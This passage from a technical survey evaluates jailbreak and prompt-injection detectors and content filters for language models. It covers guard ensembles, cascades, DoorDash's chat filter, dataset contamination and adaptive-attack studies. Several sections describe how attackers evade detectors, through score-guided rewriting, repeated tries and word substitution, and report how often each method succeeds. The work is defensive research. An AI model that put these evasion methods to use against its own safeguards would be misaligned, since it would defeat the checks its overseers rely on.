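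Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report figures that can be compared with the case where guards' misses are independent. They chose five of 19 jailbreak methods and measured how much 15 defenses reduced the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves. The last column below shows the independent case, calculated by multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each guard.

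| Guards | Reduction by each alone | Reduction together | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (86M) and WildGuard (7B), on prompts | 54.0% and 79.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama Guard (8B) and WildGuard (7B), on answers | 67.0% and 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| A pair on prompts and a pair on answers | 82.3% and 83.7% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

Every combination worked better than its best single detector, but more attacks got through than would have if the detectors failed independently. This comparison is approximate because the reductions in successful attacks are averages over five attack methods, and the attacker had between 5 and 80 tries at each goal, depending on the method.

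Prompt Guard is the only non-LLM classifier in the table. Adding it to WildGuard cut the number of successful attacks by about a third, from 20.1% to 13.3% of the original number. Utility, measured by how often an LLM preferred the protected model's answers to ordinary questions, was 9.6% lower with WildGuard alone, and adding Prompt Guard did not measurably lower it further on this test.

Guards on prompts and answers added the most protection. Rewriting the prompt or adding safety instructions to it reduced successful attacks by at most 30.5%, and the version that did so lowered utility by 13.9%. The strongest recommended system checks the prompt, modifies it and then checks the answer. It stopped 97.4% of successful attacks but added 2.16 seconds to the response time and needed guards with 43.1 billion parameters in total. Without the modification and one of the answer guards, it stopped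 94.6% and added only 0.48 seconds.

Luo and Han then tested their recommendations, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 85% to 100%. Prompt Guard and WildGuard together rejected 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the larger systems rejected 7.2% to 8.0%. Without guards, neither model rejected any. Each attack was a single prompt that the researchers had selected because it succeeded against unprotected models, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the guards.

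### Averages and learned weights

Averaging can balance out the errors of several detectors that look for the same thing, but it works badly across categories. If a post scores 0.95 on the hate detector and 0.05 on three others, the average is 0.275 and the post will probably pass.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of three bidirectional LSTMs, each with about 15 million parameters. One raises few false alarms, and another catches more attacks because it was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes, and its score is one minus the probability that the prompt is benign. GuardNet flags a prompt if the average is at least 0.65. A prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would pass because its average is 0.6, even though two of the three networks rate it more likely to be an attack than not.

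GuardNet reached an F1 of 0.92 on its developers' own 50 LLM-generated prompts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 had increased F1 from 0.77. The developers chose the threshold by trying different values on these same prompts, and they acknowledge that some of the attack patterns may also have appeared in the training data. On 200 unseen prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark, GuardNet had an AUC of 0.747 and an F1 of at most 0.714. At the threshold that gave this F1, it caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.67, assuming half the prompts are harmful.

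Some of the drop may come from a change of task, since JBB-Behaviors lists harmful goals, while GuardNet's developers set out to detect manipulation. Averaging the three networks helped on the new prompts, where one of them had an AUC of only 0.650 by itself. The improvement on the 50 home-made prompts was smaller, from 0.932 to 0.947.

Another option, called stacking, is to train a small model on the detectors' scores. It can combine weak signs that no single threshold would catch. For example, a logistic model might have a constant b of −3 and a weight of 5 for both the manipulation and deception scores. If one score is 0.4 and the other is 0, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, which the logistic function turns into 0.27. If both scores are 0.4, the sum is 1 and the result is 0.73. The fairness-aware ensemble of Sturman and colleagues also uses stacking, but with a random forest instead of a weighted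 sum.

Developers should train the stacking model on labeled texts that the detectors weren't trained on. A detector tends to be unusually accurate on its own training data, so a stacking model trained on the same texts would give it too much weight.

### Separate specialists or one shared model

Running a separate encoder for each category takes more compute, but developers can replace one encoder without affecting the others. A multi-task model reads the text once and uses the result for every category. Shared encoders generally do better in the available comparisons, though none of these comparisons tests all the kinds of detector in the cooking example.

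The main version of JurEE, from Nasrabadi's 2024 paper, is a model with shared embeddings and separate outputs, although the paper's subtitle mentions "small, specialised encoder ensembles". It assigns six labels, and its out-of-scope score for a message is the highest score among the five labels other than "banking-related". On 2,175 test messages, JurEE had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o. The gap mostly reflects the value of task-specific training data, because JurEE had trained on about 41,000 examples labeled in the same way, while GPT-4o received only a description of the labels.

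In a further test, six separate small encoders reached an F1 of 0.89, only slightly better than the 0.88 of one shared encoder of the same type. The separate encoders took 89 seconds to process the test set, and the shared one took 2.7. Six models should take about six times as long as one, so much of the 33-fold difference probably comes from how the code ran them.

Datta and Rajasekar compared five designs for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. Raudra, the multi-task design, uses one encoder for both labels but weights the tokens separately for each. Mahendra, a simpler design, uses one weighting for both. On the developers' own benchmark, Raudra was 96.2% accurate and Mahendra 94.5%. Raudra also raised fewer false alarms on four sets of harmless prompts (5.2% on average, against 8.7%). But Mahendra did slightly better on a large public collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts,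 and it led by about three prompts on a set of 125 (67 injections and 58 harmless prompts). Separate weightings therefore seem useful mainly for reducing false alarms.

Two of the other designs put a random forest or boosted trees on top of a fine-tuned encoder. They missed about 47% of the jailbreaks in the ToxicChat collection, while Raudra missed about 3%. The tree versions flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed jailbreaks.

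Zaratiana and colleagues take sharing further with GLiGuard. Its input lists the task names and labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to be checked. The encoder reads everything together, so the vector at each marker reflects both the label and the text. A small network then turns each vector into a score. Operators can leave out labels they don't need, which makes GLiGuard more flexible than an encoder with fixed outputs, but they can choose only from the labels the model supports.

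GLiGuard's average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best LLM guard in the test, which has seven billion parameters. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on short texts, while an eight-billion-parameter guard took 426. GLiGuard's training labels for harm categories and jailbreak strategies came from GPT-4.1, so its category scores are less reliable than its overall label.

If detectors share an encoder and it misreads a disguised word, all their outputs may be wrong, so the extra labels provide little protection. A service could pair the shared model with a small character-level detector, which represents the text differently and may fail on different messages.

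### Cascades and DoorDash's chat filter

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks every text and a costlier one checks only those that the first stage passes on. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ and the first passes on a share q, the average cost per text is

c₁ + qc₂

The first stage saves money but limits recall. If it clears 10% of the harmful texts, the system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second stage is, so the first threshold should be low. Services can also have the first stage block texts with very high scores and pass on only the middle range. This saves more money, but any harmless text with a very high score is blocked without a second check.

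The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade to moderate messages between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes an early version with three stages. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, and a cheap LLM cleared most of the others. A more precise LLM rated the remaining 0.2% from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, DoorDash had collected about 10 million data points and trained its own model to replace the first two stages. The model now reportedly handles 99.8% of messages alone.

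In Pereira's 2026 talk, also titled *SafeChat*, the share of messages that reach the LLM is instead "less than 10%". At four million messages a day, 0.2% means 8,000 LLM calls and 10% means 400,000. If each call takes three seconds, the average delay per message is 6 milliseconds at 0.2% and 300 milliseconds at 10%.

Pereira also says that an early analysis found a small single-digit percentage of messages to be unsafe. If 1% of messages really were unsafe, a first stage that passed on only 0.2% of messages would miss at least four fifths of the unsafe ones. More likely, the early analysis overcounted, because it relied on the free moderation service, which had low precision according to the 2025 account.

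Cascades tend to miss abuse that their first stage clears, and this system did too. Its first stage cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so the LLM never received them, even if it would have classified them correctly. DoorDash learned about the problem from complaints that reached its safety staff, then retrained the model on more examples with abbreviations. Sending a small random sample of cleared messages to the LLM might have revealed the problem earlier.

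Training data also affected the first stage's scores. Pereira recalls that the first examples of abuse came from customer complaints, so most were extreme, and the model learned to give nearly all-or-nothing scores. Adding milder examples, graded with the help of the moderation service, produced a more useful range of scores. A message now goes to the LLM if its unsafe score is above 0.5. DoorDash was on its ninth version of the model at the time of the talk.

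The LLM's ratings determine how the system responds. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but it blocks the whole message if it contains an insult. After a threat, it also lets the affected person cancel the order at no cost. In the most severe cases, it cancels the order itself and warns the sender. Human safety agents review severe or repeated offenses and can suspend an account. If DoorDash's own model goes offline, a slower external service takes over.

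Before changing a filter, DoorDash's teams can run it on past messages and have people mark the results as right or wrong. Pereira suggests about a thousand examples, because reviewers become careless when asked to label more. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of a thousand would contain only about ten unsafe ones, too few to measure recall well. A team would therefore need to add known cases of abuse.

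DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by 50% after the launch. This is more informative than a benchmark score because it measures what happened to people using the service. But the before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. DoorDash has not published the filter's recall or false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless messages it blocks.

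## Performance on data from new sources

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. If a company trains a filter on short forum comments and then runs it on long customer emails, the filter may do worse even though nobody is trying to get past it. In an attack, someone changes a text to evade the classifier. The tests below include jailbreaks and injections, but their writers did not adapt them to the detector being tested.

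### Learning the dataset instead of the task

Training sets for jailbreak detectors usually combine many public datasets, some of which contain only attacks or only harmless texts. If all the harmless texts are office emails and all the attacks are long role-play prompts, a classifier can label almost everything correctly by checking whether a text looks like an email. This shortcut also works on test texts from the same two sources, but it fails on a harmless role-play request or a prompt injection inside an email.

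In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. After he merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed. A text's source therefore determines its label in eleven of the 17 datasets.

Fomin's main classifiers were activation probes, and the model activity they used as input also indicated which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activity into a long list of mostly inactive features, which are easier to interpret.

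### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Ordinary cross-validation can't expose such shortcuts. In the five-fold version, a researcher shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Nearly every test text then has others from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the texts by source instead:

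1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Score every text in the missing dataset.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next one.
5. Calculate the results for each dataset and for all the scores together.

With logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin got an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. But the AUC was also low within some datasets, such as 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in emails, tables and code.

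Results varied widely between unseen datasets, so a good result on one is a poor predictor of results on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Fomin tried seven fixes, including giving small datasets more weight and penalizing the classifier for using information about the source. The changes in average accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the source had the worst result. It raised recall by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but cut it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about harm.

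The cause of the gap is uncertain. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was left out. Removing all 14 barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried similar information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcut features explain the gap.

### Text-only detectors

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 applies to probes. Fomin also tested released detectors that read only text, but did not retrain them with each dataset left out, so a comparable drop can't be calculated for them. The table shows the share of attacks they caught. The last row shows the Llama probe with its threshold raised to match Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate.

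| Detector | Jailbreaks | Injections in outside material | Password extraction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| deepset | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Activation probe | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% | 0.4% |

At this strict setting, Prompt Guard 2 beat the probe on all three kinds of attack. The comparison may favor the released detectors, because they may have been trained on some of these datasets, while the probe was tested only on datasets left out of its training. The perfect scores for password extraction are also suspect, because all those prompts come with the same instructions about guarding a secret password, and the detectors may have reacted only to that text.

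*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* gives more direct evidence about text encoders. An encoder was 100% accurate on a random held-out tenth of its data, but 70.1% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When three types of attack were left out of the training data, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labelling every prompt malicious would have scored.

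Adding 24 training examples of the two largest missing types, encoded and split-up instructions, raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the examples included no harmless encoded text, and the encoder learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. On a separate set of harmless prompts in new encodings, the share it classified as harmless fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

Shire and Kim found a similar problem in ordinary language. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from outside collections. Training on harmless prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similarly written prompts, but many remained on the outside prompts. A change of subject can also lead to more missed detections or false alarms. DistilBERT's recall fell to 43.5% on prompts about code. On legal text, a linear model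 kept its recall but flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts.

### Contamination and shared formats

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 injection detectors and checked for contamination, meaning test material that also appears in the training data. PIGuard, the detector designed to reduce over-blocking, had the best result on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%. Its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails. On AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents, it caught 2.1% of injections.

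Copied attacks don't fully explain the high score, because Liu tested PIGuard only on BIPIA attacks that were absent from its training data. The format of the inputs seems to matter more. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in a shop's product records, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the records containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine. The Horizon-Labs detector, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no benchmark attacks in the training sources he checked.

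Overlap also affects the results of JDPI, a detector that compares new texts with typical harmful and harmless ones. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, first fine-tuned an encoder to give texts with the same label similar embeddings. They then grouped the embeddings of each class into clusters and used the center of each cluster as a prototype. If d_h is a new text's distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b its distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

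p = e^(−d_h/T) / (e^(−d_h/T) + e^(−d_b/T))

where T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. With distances of 0.2 and 0.5 and T = 0.1, p is about 0.95.

JDPI was 94.1% accurate on WildGuardMix and 95.2% accurate on WildJailbreak when trained and tested on the same dataset. Qiu and Li also trained it on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Its average accuracy over these 12 pairings was 71.9%, compared with 70.3% for a logistic regression on the same embeddings.

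Even those averages are too high. Qiu and Li found that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share prompts, so some test prompts had appeared in the development data. JDPI scored 91–92% on the two pairings between these datasets and below 78% on all the others. Without those two pairings, the averages are 68.0% for JDPI and 66.1% for logistic regression. Some of the remaining drop comes from a change of task, since one dataset labels questions together with their answers and another labels prompts alone.

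JDPI's small lead may also be largely due to its thresholds. Across all 12 pairings, it flagged fewer harmless texts (32.6% compared with 47.3%) but missed more harmful ones (26.1% compared with 16.7%). The average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.769 and 0.764.

### Keeping an old threshold

New data can change a classifier's false positive rate at a fixed threshold, as well as how well it ranks texts. To get a false positive rate of 1%, a developer can score a sample of harmless texts and set the threshold so that only the top 1% exceed it. Suppose a gardening forum does this and gets a threshold of 0.6. It then opens a board about home security, where harmless posts mention locks and break-ins, and 8% of them score above 0.6. The false positive rate on that board is eight times the intended rate, even though the classifier and threshold are the same.

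*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in detectors that read a language model's internal activity. With its threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model it was reading. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better but exposed large gaps in detecting some types of attack.

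A shift in the data can also spoil a detector's calibration. If all the scores have moved in the same direction, the developer can recalibrate them and choose a new threshold, but neither step will separate harmful texts from harmless ones that now get the same scores.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested both possibilities on ProtectAI's detector and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's collection scored above it, then used the resulting thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028, in five tests. The first test uses the same collection as the thresholds and the last contains no attacks, although the paper calls all five "shifts".

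| Test | ProtectAI, version 2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents, missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the form of the answer, missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks, missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words, flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

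The detectors did best on jailbreaks, catching most of them even though they came from a new collection, but missed over half of the direct injections in the original collection. A separate classifier could tell the jailbreaks from the original attacks almost perfectly, so looking different from the original data was not enough to predict failure.

The third row's results warrant some caution. Its attacks are requests for things like an answer in emoji or another language, which Meta's narrower definition of an attack may not cover. The attacks in documents also come from only one benchmark, and the inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens.

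Biswas measured how confident the misses were with

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

where p is the detector's score for an attack. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. This is partly built into the method, because a missed attack must score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, S can't be lower than 0.996. Still, the average scores of missed attacks were only about 0.001 to 0.007. A cascade that passes on only middling scores would clear these attacks without a second check.

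The usual calibration error can hide such misses. On scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so an error of 0.9 on each adds just 0.06 to the overall figure.

Choosing a new threshold did not help the three detectors catch the instructions in the third row. When Biswas reset their thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents in that test, they missed 96.0% to 100% of the attacks. Their AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.63, so they could barely separate attacks from harmless documents. A small LLM judge missed 80.5% of the attacks at its old threshold, but its AUC was 0.909, so a better threshold could catch many of those it missed.

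### Checks for a sound test

Removing exact duplicates is the easiest check, but near-copies also matter. *Gate AI* (2026) describes grouping near-duplicates and prompts derived from the same original, so that no group ends up on both sides of a split. But this grouping can't make two similar sources independent. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from security researchers, checked all of its classifier's training texts against its benchmarks, yet still warns that one benchmark has the same distribution as part of the training data.

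Tests should therefore hold out whole sources, preferably several. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three test sets from outside its training sources, including one that pairs injections with harmless prompts full of trigger words. Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes minutes per dataset with logistic regression, but it can take a lot of compute with an encoder that needs fine-tuning each time. The same text can also appear in more than one source. Fomin found that 10.5% of his texts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so some "unseen" texts were already in the training data.

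Developers should fix the threshold before they see the test results. *From Detection to Decision* set its thresholds on separate calibration data and froze them, along with the models and prompts, before the final test on 47,611 texts. *Gate AI* applied one threshold to all 16 benchmarks instead of tuning it for each. Liu, by contrast, chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used for testing, which he acknowledges favors the detectors.

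Finally, the harmless texts should resemble the service's real traffic. To get realistic harmless texts for agents, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without any injected text and recorded the outputs. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of the outputs from AgentDojo, compared with only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. One false alarm can stop an agent's task, so the detector would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

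## Testing against attackers who adapt

A detector that catches 95% of the attacks in a test set can still fail against one determined person, who can reword a blocked text and try again. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense, and often succeeds where a fixed set of attacks fails.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A test has to specify what the attacker knows about the detector, how many tries they get and what counts as success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the detector's weights and can calculate how any change to a text affects its score. An attacker with access to scores can submit texts and see their scores. An attacker with access to verdicts learns only whether the detector flagged each text.

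The baking classifier described earlier gives "bake" a weight of 1.8 and "oven" a weight of 1.2, then subtracts 2.0. Suppose it flags any text that scores above 0. "Bake it in the oven" scores 1.0, so it is flagged. A user with full access can see in the list of weights that "cooker" has a weight of 0, so replacing "oven" with "cooker" lowers the score to −0.2. A user who sees only scores has to try different words and check whether the score falls. A user who sees only verdicts can't tell whether a change has helped until the text is no longer flagged, and will usually need more tries.

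Many published tests give the attacker no feedback. Shire and Kim, for example, state that their attacker draws on a fixed range of attack types and does not respond to the detector's output.

An evasion should count as a success only if the text still has its intended effect. A jailbreak has to make the model comply, and a hateful post has to remain hateful to its readers. Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

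Evasion is harder when the altered text must still work as an attack, because a change that lowers its score can also weaken its effect. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections, sampling four rewrites of each, and got working evasions at a rate of 15% to 17%. He calls this a lower bound because a stronger search or more tries would find more.

### Why the number of tries matters

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

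1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has 95% recall and the model complies with everything that gets through, an attacker has a 5% chance of success per try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. To keep that chance below 5% over 50 tries, the success rate per try could be no more than about 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent. If one goal in twenty is easy and the other nineteen are impossible, the average success rate is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% after 50 attempts. The first-attempt rate therefore can't predict success after many attempts, so a test has to measure that directly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, reports both the share of cases in which the first attempt works and the share in which at least one attempt does, over 1,024 cases for each target.

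A service can limit an attacker's attempts on its own system, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated flags. But if the detector is publicly available, as Prompt Guard 2 is, anyone can download a copy and practice on it unobserved.

### A test protocol

A sound test could proceed as follows:

1. Set the threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate on harmless texts like the service's own, then freeze it.
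2. State the attacker's access, goal and maximum number of tries.
3. Run an automated search that revises its attempts in response to the system, and give skilled people the same task.
4. Check that the texts that got through still do their work.
5. Plot the share of goals achieved against the number of tries.
6. Retrain the detector on the successful attacks and measure its false positive rate again.
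7. Run a new search against the retrained detector.

Setting the threshold comes first because nobody can evade a detector that flags everything. The last search for attacks has to be new because replaying the old ones would mostly show that the detector has learned those particular texts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can't replace these steps because its texts, though unfamiliar to the detector, weren't written in response to it.

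Human attackers are worth the expense because they find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and an automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people because many participants attacked each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

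Even a thorough test can't prove that a detector is robust. It can only fail to break it.

### Four detectors against an adaptive search

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses. Four of these screen text for injections: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are fine-tuned BERT-type encoders, and Google has not published how Model Armor works. The tests used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads. An automated search for successful attacks had up to 800 tries per scenario and received the detector's score and verdict after each one.

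The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
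| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without a detector. The researchers did not set the detectors to a common false positive rate, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from flagging more inputs overall, including harmless ones. They acknowledge that this resistance might disappear at a threshold with an acceptable number of false alarms.

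The choice of agent also affects the results. Without a detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted more of the attacks, and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding Prompt Guard 2 didn't change that rate, while Model Armor lowered it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. The rate with ProtectAI's detector was 81%, but it isn't comparable because the researchers excluded some tasks for that detector.

Resisting an attacker who sees the detector's score and has 800 tries is a demanding standard. Nasr and colleagues defend it by comparison with computer security, where researchers assume the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power. In their view, a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware isn't secure. Participants in the competition had less information. They could watch the agent's actions but didn't know which defense they faced, if any, and they still produced hundreds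 of successful attacks against the detectors.

The researchers still consider detectors a useful part of a larger defense, because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support this for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack completely, but hardly for Prompt Guard 2, which let through nearly as many of those attacks as got through with no detector. Prompt Guard 2 has done much better on collections of familiar jailbreaks, so how well a detector blocks unsophisticated attacks also depends on the kind of attack.

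### Filters against ready-made jailbreaks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, are more optimistic and argue that earlier studies exaggerated the threat by testing models without filters. They combined existing benchmarks into 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to seven language models and screened the prompts and answers with six filters. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter.

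Detection by at least one filter is a weak standard if one of the filters flags everything. The next table shows how the six filters handled the original prompts, before they were turned into jailbreaks.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (general LLM) | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
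| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard (later PIGuard) | 47% | 6% |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so its near-perfect detection of jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The conclusion still holds without it, but only because of o3, which let through at most 9% of the attempts from any method. Filtering with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample. InjecGuard, the other small encoder, was much less consistent. In the tests with Mistral 7B, it stopped every attempt from some methods but let through 53% to 57% of the attempts from each of four others.

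Using all the filters together would also block many harmless prompts. If Prompt Guard were removed and a prompt were blocked whenever any of the other five filters flagged it, the false positive rate would be 14% if their false alarms overlapped completely and about 36% if they were independent. The harmless prompts were difficult, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

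The main difference from the study by Nasr and colleagues is that most of these jailbreaks were designed to beat only the model. Xin and colleagues tested how much this matters by running one automated jailbreak method against Mistral 7B, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. The standard version stopped searching once it beat the model, while the adaptive version continued until the answer also passed the filter.

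| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter, attacker ignores it | 28.4% |
| Filter, attacker takes it into account | 88.3% |

The filter cut the success rate by 69 percentage points when the attacker ignored it, but by only 9 when the attacker adapted to it. The adaptive attacker needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues describe this as meaningfully more work for the attacker, but one or two extra rounds would hardly deter someone using an automated tool.

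This comparison shows that the same filter can look strong or weak depending only on what the attacker is trying to get past. It covers one filter, one model and one attack method, so it can't account for the whole gap between the two studies, which also differ in subject, as one mostly concerns jailbreaks and the other injections.

### Ten tries against a layered defense

In both studies, the adaptive attacker had more feedback as well as more tries. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of extra tries. Most of the defenses it tests are instructions to the model rather than classifiers. A "self-reminder" repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message. "Spotlighting" marks the message as data that the model should not obey. The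 layered defense combines both, then has the model review its own answer in a separate context before releasing it.

The researchers used 300 harmful requests and two small open models. They first gave each defense one fixed prompt per request, then let another language model try up to ten times. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten tries |
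|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 9.7% rate would grow to about 64% after ten tries, and a 4.0% rate to about 34%. The measured rates for the layered defense were 45.0% and 11.7%, so some requests are evidently much harder than others. The fixed test was still a poor guide to the risk. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked about equal with fixed prompts, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often after ten tries.

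Most of the increase over the fixed prompts on Qwen came from trying again. On a sample of 100 requests, the fixed prompts beat the layered defense on 11. The adaptive attacker beat it on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it could read the replies. The difference between 41 and 48 is small enough to be chance, so hiding the model's replies would probably not help much.

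The same classifier labeled which attempts had succeeded, and the attacker saw those labels, so some successes may exploit the classifier's errors. The layered defense also raised the rate of false refusals on 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

An earlier version of the defense shows a risk of cascades. To spare harmless users, it used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and the cleared requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. The researchers removed the classifier and applied the protection to every prompt.

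Such tests can be run on modest hardware. The eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours, and the attacker and the defended model fit on a single consumer graphics card.

### Rewriting posts to pass moderation

People who post on social platforms adapt too, and their texts must still get their message across to human readers. For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts cover advertising, gambling and fraud, pornography, spam and abuse. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups with similar content. A language model then developed a rewriting strategy for each group over 12 rounds, using the moderator's responses.

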